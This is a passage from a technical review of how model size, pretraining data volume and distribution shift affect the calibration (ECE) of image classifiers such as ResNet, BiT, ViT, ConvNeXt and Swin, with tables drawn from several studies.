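Guo and colleagues supported this with the training record of a 110-layer ResNet. At epoch 250 they cut the learning rate to a tenth, and both the error and the loss on test images dropped at once. The test loss then rose again, while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting in its probabilities but not in its choice of class, so stopping training at the best accuracy would have produced a network with poor probabilities.

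Guo et al. (2017) wrote that they could not claim causality, and two of their other results suggest that size does not fully explain the larger networks' worse calibration. First, increasing weight decay lowered the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet, even well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Large networks of that period typically had little weight decay, so some of the harm attributed to size may have come from the way people trained them. Second, temperature scaling reduced ECE on CIFAR-100 to 1.26% for the ResNet and 2.02% for LeNet. The larger network was then better calibrated, so its excess calibration error had come almost entirely from being overconfident on average.

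*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) reports that networks are typically well calibrated on the images they were trained on, whether they have too few parameters to fit those images or more than enough. This is compatible with the 2017 account, since a network that gets every training image right with nearly 100% confidence is calibrated on them. The miscalibration appears on new images, when the network's accuracy falls but its confidence doesn't. If so, extra size should worsen calibration only where it increases the difference between how a network behaves on new images and on its training images, and the effect need not be the same on every dataset.

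### Tens of thousands of small networks

A much larger experiment on model size suggests that the dataset does matter. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* used NATS-Bench, a public collection of trained convolutional networks built for research on automated architecture search. The study covers 117,702 networks, from 39,234 architectures trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, which has 120 ImageNet classes with images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels.

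Of the 39,234 architectures, 32,768 differ only in width. Each has five adjustable layers, and each layer has one of eight widths from 8 to 64 filters. Comparing them isolates the effect of size better than comparing published models, because the design and training recipe stay the same.

On CIFAR-10, calibration got worse over the first few size groups and then improved in larger networks, but on ImageNet16-120 it got worse with size. The difference was clearest among networks with the same width in every layer. Widening them from 8 to 64 filters had a modest effect on CIFAR-10 but raised ECE from about 3% to about 8% on ImageNet16-120. One plausible reason, which the study did not test, is that the ImageNet images are harder, so a wide network can fit the training images far better than it can classify new ones.

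The study suggests that survivorship bias may explain the older belief that larger models are worse calibrated. Researchers publish and compare the small networks that work well and forget the ones that don't, so small networks look better calibrated than they typically are. This is a reasonable criticism of comparisons between published models, but it applies less to the 2017 experiments, in which Guo and colleagues systematically varied one ResNet. The result on ImageNet16-120 also agrees with theirs.

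These results are limited evidence about the large models in the 2021 comparison because the networks are tiny, they had no pretraining, and the size results come from ordinary test images. A trend in the unscaled figures may also disappear after temperature scaling, when each network has its own temperature. Among the architectures that differ in internal structure, the study found almost no correlation on CIFAR-10 between a network's ECE before and after scaling.

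### Larger models under corruption

Minderer and colleagues found that calibration on ordinary images also worsens with size in large pretrained models, but much less than in the 2017 result. The largest ViT had about seven times as many parameters as the smallest and an error rate nearly eight percentage points lower, while its ECE was only slightly higher, at 1.7% compared with 1.0%. ResNeXt-WSL was the only family whose calibration improved with size.

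The trend reversed under corruption. At low severity on ImageNet-C, the larger models had little or no advantage in ECE, but at high severity they were better calibrated than the smaller ones in most families. In the three best families, error and ECE both rose more slowly with severity for the larger models, and larger and smaller models differed much less in ECE than in error.

The 2017 mechanism explains why the reversal was clearest after temperature scaling. If a larger network is more overconfident on ordinary images, its extra overconfidence carries over to corrupted images and hides any advantage it has there. Temperature scaling removes that excess, leaving differences in how well the networks' confidence falls as the images get worse, and the larger networks did better on that.

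Minderer and colleagues write that calibration improves with model size under distribution shift, though elsewhere they limit this claim to "most model families". The improvement could also be explained by accuracy, since larger models lose less of it when images are corrupted. ECE and error were strongly correlated under shift in every family, so a larger model could have a lower ECE because it makes fewer mistakes.

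### The same question on natural shifts

Pinto and colleagues published results on shifts other than artificial corruption. These results do not support their statement that ECE typically decreases within a family as the number of parameters increases, which they say agrees with the 2021 study. The table gives the ECE, in per cent and without temperature scaling, of the smallest and largest model in each family, using the image preprocessing that the timm library recommends for each model.

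| Family | Ordinary images | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT (R50x1 to R152x4) | 1.58 → 6.28 | 1.75 → 10.94 | 10.01 → 11.50 | 18.39 → 25.47 | 19.73 → 12.17 |
| ConvNeXt (B to XL) | 2.87 → 2.40 | 2.91 → 4.00 | 2.57 → 2.92 | 8.87 → 11.15 | 8.28 → 7.54 |
| ViT (B/16 to L/16) | 1.39 → 1.72 | 4.67 → 5.52 | 5.28 → 2.88 | 12.74 → 10.56 | 23.51 → 12.55 |
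| Swin (B to L) | 8.52 → 5.65 | 5.11 → 3.24 | 2.11 → 2.29 | 7.50 → 8.73 | 8.57 → 6.82 |

ECE rose with model size in nine of the 16 comparisons (four shifted sets by four families). ImageNet-A is the only set on which it fell in every family. On ImageNet-Sketch it rose for BiT, Swin and ConvNeXt, increasing at each step in size for ConvNeXt (8.87%, 10.31% and 11.15%). The ConvNeXts trained only on ImageNet show the same pattern with smaller changes. Going from Base to Large raised their ECE by 0.2 to 0.6 points on every set except ImageNet-A, where it fell by about one point. Changes this small could be due to chance, since there is only one trained network per size, but the BiT changes are too large for that.

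Even on ImageNet-A, BiT-R152x2 had the lowest ECE in the BiT family, 10.37%. The largest model, BiT-R152x4, is twice as wide, but its ECE was 1.8 to 6.3 points higher on each of the five sets, and its accuracy on ordinary images was only 0.3 points higher.

### Confidence and accuracy both rise with size

The BiT figures look contradictory until confidence and accuracy are separated. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. This seems to be true of the BiTs on the two sets with the highest error, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, because ECE comes out the same or almost the same with two different ways of binning. Adding ECE to accuracy then gives an estimate of average confidence:

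| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Average confidence (estimated) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | BiT-R50x1 | 24.7% | 43% | 18.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | BiT-R152x4 | 41.2% | 67% | 25.5% |
| ImageNet-A | BiT-R50x1 | 26.9% | 47% | 19.7% |
| ImageNet-A | BiT-R152x4 | 58.5% | 71% | 12.2% |

From the smallest BiT model to the largest, confidence rose by about 24 points on both ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. Accuracy rose by 16 points on ImageNet-Sketch and by 32 on ImageNet-A. The largest model was better calibrated on ImageNet-A only because accuracy rose more than confidence.

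That unusual gain in accuracy may be partly due to how ImageNet-A was built. It contains pictures that a 50-layer ResNet misclassified, and BiT-R50x1, the smallest BiT, is also a 50-layer ResNet. The selection probably lowers its accuracy more than that of the 152-layer versions, which would exaggerate the effect of size in this family.

The lack of temperature scaling probably explains part of the rise in ECE on the other sets. By the same arithmetic, BiT-R152x4 has an average confidence of about 91% on ordinary images and is right on 84.5% of them. A temperature fitted on ordinary images would remove those six points of overconfidence and also lower the network's confidence on shifted images. The smallest BiT, with an ECE of 1.58% on ordinary images, would change much less. This could remove most of the nine-point rise in ECE on ImageNet-V2, whose images are close to the ordinary ones.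 The effect is harder to guess on ImageNet-Sketch, where even the smallest BiT is overconfident by 18 points.

Temperature scaling probably would not remove the whole effect of model size on BiT's calibration on ordinary images. Minderer and colleagues found an ECE after scaling of about 1.8% for BiT-R50x1 and between 2.4% and 3.1% for BiT-R101x3, depending on the pretraining data. The larger network was worse calibrated with all three pretraining sets.

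A network that starts out underconfident should show the opposite trend, because becoming more confident brings its confidence closer to its accuracy. This may be why Swin's ECE on ordinary images falls from 8.52% to 5.65% as the model gets larger. Hekler and colleagues found that several newer networks had lower ECE on ImageNet-V2 than on ordinary images, which is what underconfidence would produce.

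Tests on other natural shifts also give little evidence that larger models are better calibrated. Roschewitz and colleagues found that, among networks trained from scratch, ECE on ordinary and shifted images tended to rise with model size. They also found that a ViT-B fine-tuned from DINOv2, a model pretrained on a large collection of images without labels, was better calibrated than a ViT-B trained from scratch. Since the two are the same size, the improvement came from pretraining. Large models are usually pretrained on more data than small ones, so a comparison that does not control for pretraining can easily attribute its benefit to size.

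### Opposite trends in different families

The survey of 523 classifiers by Galil and colleagues provides the broadest evidence on ordinary images. Across all the classifiers, the rank correlation between the number of parameters and ECE was nearly zero. Within single families it was often strong, but positive in some and negative in others. In the table, +1 means that calibration always improves with size within the family, and −1 means that it always worsens.

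| Family | Models | Correlation of size with better calibration |
|---|---|---|
| XCiT | 28 | +0.94 |
| NFNet | 13 | +0.81 |
| ResNeXt, weakly supervised | 4 | +0.80 |
| ViT, less well calibrated group | 26 | +0.41 |
| ResNet | 33 | +0.03 |
| XCiT with distillation | 28 | +0.02 |
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.29 |
| ViT, better calibrated group | 31 | −0.67 |
| BiT | 8 | −0.85 |
| DLA | 10 | −0.90 |
| RegNetX | 12 | −0.96 |

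XCiT is a transformer that computes attention between features instead of between patches, and DLA is a convolutional network that merges the outputs of many layers. Their opposite trends do not reflect a general difference between transformers and convolutional networks, because NFNet is convolutional and its calibration improves with size, while the calibration of the better group of ViTs gets worse. These opposite trends cancel when the families are pooled, so the overall correlation is near zero even though calibration changes with size within some families. A model's size is therefore almost useless for predicting its calibration unless its family is also known.

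The survey agrees with the 2021 study on the families they have in common. Larger BiTs are worse calibrated, and so are larger ViTs in the better group, which includes ViTs trained with the original recipe. The weakly supervised ResNeXts are again the exception. They are probably the same four networks that Minderer and colleagues tested, so the survey confirms the earlier measurement with different binning but adds no new models. It is also unclear whether hashtags are the reason for the exception. Six ResNets trained by a related method, also on a very large collection of weakly labelled images, had a correlation of −0.83.

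The most informative rows are for models that share a design and differ only in training. Among XCiT models trained in the ordinary way, larger ones were almost always better calibrated, but this relationship disappeared with distillation. In the two groups of ViTs, the relationship between size and calibration ran in opposite directions. So for a given architecture, the effect of size on calibration depends on the training recipe, as the level of calibration does.

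Average confidence could account for this too. If larger models are generally more confident, they will look worse under a training recipe that leaves models overconfident and better under one that leaves them underconfident. Repeating the correlations after temperature scaling would test this explanation. Galil and colleagues computed ECEs after temperature scaling for all 523 models, but did not include them in their comparison of families by size.

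These correlations are based on ranks, so a family whose ECE rises from 2.0% to 2.2% can score −1 just as easily as one whose ECE triples. With only four models, a perfect ordering in one direction would occur by chance once in 24 tries. A higher ECE also does not always make a model's confidence less useful. Larger DLA models had higher ECE but were better at giving their correct predictions more confidence than their mistakes, while larger XCiT models had lower ECE but were worse at this. A hospital that sends the least confident 10% of cases to a doctor would care more about how the cases are ranked than about the exact percentages, and might be better off with the larger DLA.

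The survey used only ordinary images, so it cannot test the 2021 claim that larger models hold up better under corruption. It does show that one step of the 2021 argument doesn't apply to every family. Minderer and colleagues could rule out size as the explanation for the gap between BiT and ViT because a larger BiT is more accurate but worse calibrated, which keeps it on the same accuracy-calibration curve as smaller BiTs. In a family such as XCiT, accuracy and calibration improve together, and a larger model can beat a smaller one from another family on both measures. A gap between such a family and another could therefore be due entirely to which sizes the researchers tested.

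## How much the volume of pretraining data matters

The 2021 argument for architecture also depends on ruling out pretraining volume as the cause of the gaps between families. Only BiT models were used to test this, and the results are good evidence for ordinary ImageNet photographs. Later studies of shifted images found much larger benefits from pretraining, but they changed more than the number of pretraining images.

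The effect of data volume on calibration is hard to isolate. A network pretrained on 300 million images instead of 1.3 million has usually also been trained on different subjects, with different labels and for longer, and any of these differences could affect calibration.

### BiT with 1.3 to 300 million images

Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on three collections and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. They give exact ECEs on ordinary images, after temperature scaling, for two of the models:

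| Model | ImageNet, 1.3 million | ImageNet-21K, 12.8 million | JFT, 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 1.85% | 1.82% | 1.85% |
| BiT-R101x3 | 2.72% | 3.11% | 2.36% |

A more than 200-fold increase in data made no difference to the smaller model's ECE. The larger model's ECE varied by 0.75 points, not much less than the gap of about one point between transformers and BiT on these images. But it rose with the first increase in data and fell with the second, so there is no trend, and a difference this size between single training runs could be chance.

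More pretraining data improved accuracy, especially for the larger models. At the same ECE, a more accurate BiT is a better model, so the extra data helped BiT when accuracy and calibration are compared together, but not enough to change the order of the families.

The three versions of BiT also differed in how long they trained. To separate the effects of data volume and training length, Minderer and colleagues pretrained new BiT models on random subsets of JFT and of ImageNet-21K. In one set of runs they varied the number of images and kept the number of training steps (weight updates, each from one batch of images) constant, so a network with a tenth of the images saw each one ten times as often. In the other set they kept the images constant and varied the steps. Every network had its own complete learning-rate schedule, so the short runs were not long runs stopped early.

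The number of pretraining images had little consistent effect on ECE. Longer training made the networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. For BiT-R101x3, a longer run raised accuracy from 76.8% to 82.4% and ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%. This trend is not robust, because Minderer and colleagues show that the relationship between accuracy and ECE among their BiT models can change direction with the number of bins used to compute ECE.

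These are the best-controlled experiments on volume in this literature, since the architecture, the source of the images and the training objective stayed the same. Their main limitation is that the paper and its supplement report ECE for these runs only on ordinary ImageNet. The only result on shifted images concerns a user who can either accept a prediction or reject it for a fixed penalty. On ImageNet-R, as on ordinary images, the network with longer pretraining had a lower overall penalty in most of the settings tested. That penalty depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so we can't tell from it how either the number of images or the length of training affected calibration under shift.

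These experiments included only BiT models. They suggest that more pretraining data does not make BiT as well calibrated as ViT on ordinary images, but they don't show that ViT would stay better calibrated if it were pretrained on less data.

### Four billion images and a smaller ViT

A comparison in the survey of 523 classifiers suggests that data volume is not decisive for ViTs either, though it measured ranking rather than calibration. Ranking was scored as the chance that a correct prediction gets more confidence than a wrong one. Galil and colleagues compared the ViTs in their survey with Plex L, which was pretrained on four billion images. Plex L is the largest version of Plex, a modified ViT designed partly to produce good uncertainty estimates. A ranking score of 50% is no better than guessing, and the models in the survey scored between 77% and 88%, with a median of 85%.

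Plex L scored 87.7%. Eighteen ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K beat it, including a ViT-L/16 that scored 88.5% with fewer parameters than Plex L, and two small variants with 22 and 36 million parameters. The differences are minor, because Plex L is itself near the top of the range, but they are surprising because Plex L had roughly 300 times as much pretraining data.

This evidence is about ranking, not calibration. Galil and colleagues could not compare calibration directly because the Plex developers had not published a clear ECE for ImageNet, only an average slightly below 1% over ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Six ViTs in the survey had a similar ECE on ImageNet alone, but Plex's ECE on ImageNet could be higher or lower than its average. The comparison also used only ordinary images, and Plex differs from a standard ViT in design as well as in the number of pretraining images.

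### ConvNeXt and Swin with and without ImageNet-21K

Pretraining made a much larger difference when Pinto and colleagues tested shifted images. They compared two versions of each of three networks, one trained on ImageNet alone and one pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Each cell in the table gives the figure without the extra pretraining first, then the figure with it. All figures are in per cent, without temperature scaling.

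| Network | Measure | Ordinary images | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Accuracy | 83.7 → 85.5 | 73.7 → 75.4 | 51.7 → 62.5 | 38.3 → 48.6 | 35.8 → 52.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ECE | 3.33 → 2.87 | 5.55 → 2.91 | 8.18 → 2.57 | 22.78 → 8.87 | 22.55 → 8.28 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Accuracy | 84.2 → 86.3 | 74.0 → 76.8 | 53.9 → 64.6 | 40.1 → 50.1 | 40.5 → 58.2 |
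| ConvNeXt-L | ECE | 3.86 → 2.27 | 5.74 → 3.72 | 8.50 → 3.00 | 23.40 → 10.31 | 21.42 → 7.57 |
| Swin-B | Accuracy | 83.1 → 84.8 | 72.1 → 75.1 | 47.2 → 59.8 | 32.6 → 45.4 | 34.4 → 49.9 |
| Swin-B | ECE | 5.08 → 8.52 | 5.29 → 5.11 | 8.72 → 2.11 | 22.83 → 7.50 | 20.43 → 8.57 |

For ConvNeXt-B, pretraining reduced ECE by only half a point on ordinary images, but by about 14 points on both ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. The BiT experiments also found little effect on ordinary images. The two studies may well describe the same behaviour, but they would seem to contradict each other if the BiT models had been tested only on ordinary images and the ConvNeXts only on drawings.

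On the two hardest sets, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, pretraining also affects calibration far more than architecture does. Pretraining changes each network's ECE by 12 to 15 points, whereas ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B without it are within about two points of each other. Comparing a pretrained transformer with an unpretrained convolutional network on these sets would therefore mostly measure the effect of pretraining.

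Swin-B is a partial exception. With pretraining, its ECE rose from 5.08% to 8.52% on ordinary images and hardly changed on ImageNet-V2, but it improved as much as ConvNeXt's on the other three sets. The pretrained Swin-B seems likely to be underconfident on ordinary images, and if so, temperature scaling would remove part of its apparent gain. This is less of a concern for the ConvNeXts, because their ECE on ordinary images is below 4% with or without pretraining, so their average confidence was already within four points of their accuracy.

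Pretraining seems to have lowered ECE mostly by making the networks right more often at about the same level of confidence. On the two hardest sets, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, adding ECE to accuracy gives an estimate of average confidence, as it did for the BiTs. By this estimate, pretraining changed ConvNeXt-B's average confidence from about 61% to 57% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 58% to 61% on ImageNet-A. For all three networks, average confidence on these sets moved by less than four points in either direction, while accuracy rose by 10 to 18 points. These results don't settle whether a comparison of calibration should adjust for such gains in accuracy.

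Pretraining improved the ranking of predictions by confidence less than it improved calibration. Pinto and colleagues found that it raised the score for separating right predictions from wrong ones by only 0.02 to 0.05, out of a maximum of 1, on ordinary images as well as on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. A doctor who reviews the least confident cases would benefit less than the fall in ECE suggests.

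The comparison leaves out BiT and ViT because few developers release versions trained on ImageNet alone. Pinto and colleagues explain that this is partly because some of these designs don't perform well without more data. The comparison therefore lacks the networks most likely to need pretraining. It also has only one network of each kind, although changes of 14 points are too large to attribute to chance. ImageNet-21K is larger than ImageNet and also has about 21 times as many categories. A network that learns to tell them apart may acquire features that it would not learn from more images of the same 1,000 classes.

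### Real shifts in other kinds of images

Roschewitz and colleagues found a similar benefit outside ImageNet. They trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks, with test sets that differ from the training images in realistic ways. In one task, the classifiers grade eye disease in retinal photographs taken in different countries with equipment ranging from good scanners to mobile phones. Another task uses mammograms from different scanners. In a third, the classifiers are trained on photographs of objects and tested on clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches.

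The study's design implies that 240 of the classifiers started from random weights, using six architectures: two ResNets, EfficientNet, MobileNet, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B. The other 180 were fine-tuned from foundation models, which are networks pretrained on large general datasets for use in many tasks. DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and MAE were used for every task, and BioMedCLIP was added for the four medical tasks. Each combination of network and task appears five times, with a different loss function each time.

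Roschewitz and colleagues found that fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch, whichever method the researchers used to correct the confidences afterwards. For the classifiers trained from scratch, they used a recent correction method that sets a separate temperature for each image and had done well in earlier tests on corrupted images. The fine-tuned models still did better on average, both on ECE and on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Their advantage was clearer on the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, and they were more accurate too.

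This is stronger evidence than the ConvNeXt comparison that pretraining helps under realistic shifts, because it covers many more networks and tasks. It is weaker evidence about volume, because it compares some pretraining with none and so can't show whether 100 million images are better than 10 million. The results for the foundation models are also averages over four or five networks pretrained on different datasets with different methods, which hides any differences between the networks.

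The baseline also had little data. The retinal task has 35,126 training images, fewer than 3% as many as ImageNet, and a ViT-B that starts from random weights has only those to learn from. Part of the benefit of pretraining probably comes from making up for this shortage, and that part may not apply to networks that already have ImageNet's 1.3 million images. Even the foundation models still needed correction, since one fitted with a small number of unrelated texture pictures considerably improved their calibration under shift.

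### Pretraining on satellite images

If more pretraining helps mainly because a larger collection is more likely to contain images like the test images, then pretraining on images of the same kind should help most. This has some support, since drawings in the Instagram pretraining set of ResNeXt-WSL probably helped that model on ImageNet-R. But an August 2026 study of satellite images found the opposite for calibration.

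*Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 networks on classifying satellite and aerial images. (A 2025 survey of 326 models by Hesse and colleagues has the same main title.) Eight networks had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. The researchers kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained the same kind of single-layer classifier on top of each network.

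The networks were tested on four datasets, then tested again with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur added to the images at five severities. The table gives percentages averaged over the four datasets, with the corruptions at severity 3. The last three rows are for individual networks.

| Pretraining | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | ECE, cloud | ECE, noise | ECE, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
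| Satellite images, average of eight | 84.7 | 3.4 | 40 | 69 | 17 |
| Ordinary photographs, average of seven | 83.9 | 3.8 | 24 | 43 | 7 |
| Satellite images, DINOv3 method, ViT-L | 87.7 | 2.5 | 33 | 71 | 20 |
| Ordinary photographs, DINOv3 method, ConvNeXt-L | 85.4 | 4.8 | 26 | 28 | 9 |
| Ordinary photographs with labels, ViT-L/16 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 21 | 43 | 4 |

On clean images the two groups were almost equal in both accuracy and calibration. Under corruption, the networks pretrained on satellite images had the higher average ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, and the error was nearly always overconfidence. The blur results are the most informative because average accuracy at severity 3 was still 66%, compared with 34% for cloud and 15% for noise. When accuracy is as low as it was for cloud and noise, ECE mostly measures how confident a network is when it is wrong.

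The satellite group was only slightly less accurate under corruption, so accuracy doesn't explain the calibration gap. Temperature scaling doesn't remove the gap either. With cloud corruption at severity 3, scaling changed the satellite group's average ECE from 40.0% to 40.3% and the other group's from 24.1% to 25.1%.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that satellite pretraining makes a network's internal representation too rigid. They measured how much of the representation's structure survived image corruption, on a scale where 1 means no change. The satellite networks averaged 0.82 and the others 0.61. If the representation barely changes when an image is blurred, the final layer's confidence is unlikely to fall, even though the information needed to classify the image is gone. They present this as a hypothesis because their evidence is correlational. One satellite network, Panopticon, was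 rigid but also the least prone of all the networks to confident mistakes on heavily altered images.

Several things besides the subject of the images could explain the gap. Pretraining on ordinary photographs often includes blurring the images and changing their colours, while most satellite pretraining uses only cropping, flipping and hiding parts of the image. The models pretrained on photographs may therefore have already trained on images similar to the corrupted test images. Developers tend to leave cloudy images out of satellite collections, but this can't be the main reason, because the gap is just as clear with blur and noise. The groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe.

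Two comparisons in the table narrow this down a little. The satellite ViT-L and the ConvNeXt-L were both trained with DINOv3, but on different images. The satellite ViT-L and the supervised ViT-L/16 have similar designs but were trained on different images with different methods. In both pairs, the satellite network was worse calibrated under all three corruptions at severity 3. The only difference the two pairs share is the training images, along with any accompanying change in augmentation. Two pairs are too few to settle the matter, and a fine-tuned backbone could behave differently.

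A pretraining set can contain the right subject, such as fields seen from above, but no images with the kind of corruption found in the images the network will be used on. In ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the shift is a change of style, and a large web collection can include images in those styles. For blur and noise, data augmentation may matter more than the choice of pretraining set.

### The training objective

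These studies also differ in their training objective, the task a network learns during pretraining. The gap between SimCLR and BiT, both ResNets, already suggested that the objective affects calibration.

The satellite study provides similar, tentative evidence. Six of its eight satellite networks learned to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, and the other two learned to match the outputs of a second network trained alongside them. With cloud at severity 3, the average ECE was about 44% for the first six and 28% for the other two. Lehmann and colleagues caution that two networks are too few for a conclusion.

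Isolating the effect of data volume would require pretraining networks of one architecture with one objective on nested subsets of a single dataset, then testing them on shifted images. Minderer and colleagues came close with the BiT runs on subsets of JFT. The only thing missing was ECE on the shifted sets, which they could have reported without further training.

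## What comparing models at equal accuracy shows

Under distribution shift, more accurate models are usually better calibrated, so a family may have low ECE on shifted images only because it is more accurate. Minderer and colleagues therefore compared families at equal accuracy. This comparison suits some questions, but it can hide part of the effect of size and pretraining on calibration.

### Why the two kinds of error rise together

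Minderer and colleagues expect some correlation between ECE and classification error because random noise in a model's scores increases both. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a picture a raw score of 2 for "lynx" and 0 for "Persian cat", and no other class has a realistic chance. It predicts "lynx" with 88% confidence, and 88% of such pictures are lynxes. If blur adds noise that changes the scores to 0.5 for "lynx" and 1 for "Persian cat", the classifier predicts "Persian cat" with 62% confidence, but only 12% of such pictures are Persian cats. The noise has reduced the chance of a correct answer from 88% to 12% and made the confidence 50 points too high.

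Noise can also harm calibration without lowering the classifier's accuracy. If two classes are equally likely and both get a score of 0, the confidence is 50%, as it should be. If noise changes the scores to 1 and −1, the confidence rises to 88%, but the classifier is still right only half the time.

The strong correlation in the 2021 data fits this account, but the account doesn't predict how much ECE should rise for a given loss of accuracy, and that amount differed between families.

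### Three ways to adjust for accuracy

The simplest adjustment is to compare Pareto fronts, the families' curves of accuracy against ECE. This requires no assumption about how accuracy and ECE are related, and the Pareto-optimal models rarely changed when Minderer and colleagues computed ECE differently. However, the most accurate model in a comparison is always Pareto-optimal, even if it is badly calibrated, so a very accurate model such as the largest ViT does well partly because of its accuracy alone.

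A second adjustment uses two measures that need no bins. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the true class, 0 for the others), summed over classes and averaged over images. Negative log-likelihood (NLL), which temperature scaling minimises, is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the true class. If a classifier gives a picture 84% for "Persian cat", 11% for "lynx" and 4% for "candle", and the picture shows a Persian cat, the Brier score is 0.04 and the NLL is 0.17. If the picture shows a lynx, the scores are 1.50 and 2.21.

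Both measures reward accuracy as well as calibration. A classifier that gave each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes a probability of 0.1% would have an ECE of 0 on the validation set, but a Brier score of almost 1 and an NLL of 6.9. To remove the effect of accuracy, Minderer and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts each measure from the error rate, and kept the residual:

$$\text{residual}_i = y_i - (\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i)$$

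Here $x_i$ is the error rate of model $i$, $y_i$ is its Brier score or NLL, and $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are the line's intercept and slope. If the line predicts a Brier score of 0.30 at a 20% error rate, a model with that error rate and a score of 0.28 has a residual of −0.02, which is better than expected for its accuracy. The differences between families were similar to those on ECE.

The residuals depend on more than calibration. Of two calibrated models with equal accuracy, the one that separates easy pictures from hard ones more sharply gets the better Brier score. The line also has one slope for all families. If the more accurate families are also better calibrated, the slope absorbs some of the difference between families, and the residuals understate that difference.

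The third adjustment fits a curve within each family:

$$\text{ECE} = a \times \text{error}^k$$

The exponent $k$ determines how fast ECE grows, since doubling the error multiplies ECE by $2^k$. The constant $a$ is the ECE that the curve would reach at 100% error, where ECE equals the average confidence. For example, if $k = 2$, a family with $a = 0.20$ has an ECE of 0.8% at 20% error and 5% at 50% error, while a family with $a = 0.36$ has 1.4% and 9%. The values at 50% error match those of ViT and BiT, respectively, on ImageNet-C after temperature scaling. The second family's ECE is always 1.8 times the first's, but the gap grows from 0.6 points to 4. A small gap on ordinary images and a large one under corruption may therefore reflect the same difference in $a$.

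Minderer and colleagues take $a$ and $k$ to describe a family's intrinsic calibration, beyond its ECE on any one test set. The curve fits some families well, such as ResNeXt-WSL, but not all. Each family also has only one to five networks, and most of their results come from altered copies of the same photographs, so the fit describes those networks better than it describes their design.

### Five networks with about 74% accuracy

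The 2021 comparison did not include ConvNeXt, but Pinto and colleagues report results for several networks with nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet-V2. The figures below are percentages, without temperature scaling. The last four columns give results on ordinary images, then on ImageNet-V2.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Pretraining beyond ImageNet | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | Accuracy, V2 | ECE, V2 |
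|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | None | 83.73 | 3.33 | 73.69 | 5.55 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 | None | 84.16 | 3.86 | 74.01 | 5.74 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | ImageNet-21K | 84.33 | 1.72 | 74.15 | 5.52 |
| BiT-R152x2 | 232 | ImageNet-21K | 84.17 | 2.96 | 73.46 | 6.30 |
| BiT-R152x4 | 936 | ImageNet-21K | 84.49 | 6.28 | 74.36 | 10.94 |

ConvNeXt-B and ViT-L/16 have almost identical ECEs on ImageNet-V2, while BiT-R152x4's is about twice as high. Whether a network is convolutional does not explain these results, because ConvNeXt-B and BiT-R152x4 are both convolutional and ViT-L/16 is not. The high ECE is not shared by the whole BiT family either, since BiT-R152x2's ECE is less than a point above ViT-L/16's. Temperature scaling would probably bring BiT-R152x4 closer to the others.

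BiT does better than ViT in some pairs. On ImageNet-V2, BiT-R50x1 is more accurate than ViT-B/16 (68.0% against 65.9%) and better calibrated (ECE of 1.75% against 4.67%), although this ViT-B/16 is a weak one. On ImageNet-A, BiT-R50x3 and ViT-L/16 are 46.7% and 46.4% accurate, with ECEs of 11.66% and 12.55%. The difference of about one point in ECE could be chance, but even a tie is notable because ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a ResNet got wrong.

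The result also depends on which test set is used to match accuracy. ConvNeXt-L without extra pretraining, ViT-L/16 and BiT-R152x4 are within 0.4 points of each other in accuracy on ordinary images, but on ImageNet-R ViT-L/16 is 61.8% accurate and the other two about 54%. Their ImageNet-R ECEs of 8.50%, 2.88% and 11.50%, respectively, are therefore not a comparison at equal accuracy. The ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* also have equal accuracy on ordinary images but not necessarily on ImageNet-R, where ConvNeXt-B had the lower ECE.

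### What holding accuracy fixed removes

ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K has an ECE of only 2.91% on ImageNet-V2. It is missing from the table, which compares only models of equal accuracy, because pretraining also raised its accuracy to 75.4%. This omission could make pretraining seem to do little for calibration, since ConvNeXt-B without ImageNet-21K pretraining ties with a pretrained ViT-L/16.

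Statisticians call this problem conditioning on a mediator, a variable on the path from a cause to its effect. *Regression and Causality* (2020) explains that holding a mediator fixed blocks the part of the effect that passes through it, which biases an estimate of the total effect. Holding fixed a variable that the mediator influences can also bias the estimate. This matters here because accuracy may not cause good calibration. If pretraining makes a network's scores less noisy, and this improves both accuracy and calibration, then noise is the mediator and accuracy is one of its consequences. Comparing networks of equal accuracy would still remove much of pretraining's calibration benefit from the estimate.

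ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-A shows how much the choice can matter. With pretraining, its error rate fell from 64.2% to 47.4% and its ECE from 22.55% to 8.28%, a total improvement of 14.3 points. How much of this remains at fixed accuracy depends on how ECE normally changes with error:

- If ECE is proportional to error ($k = 1$), the fall in error alone would bring ECE down to 16.6%. Pretraining then accounts for a further 8.4 points.
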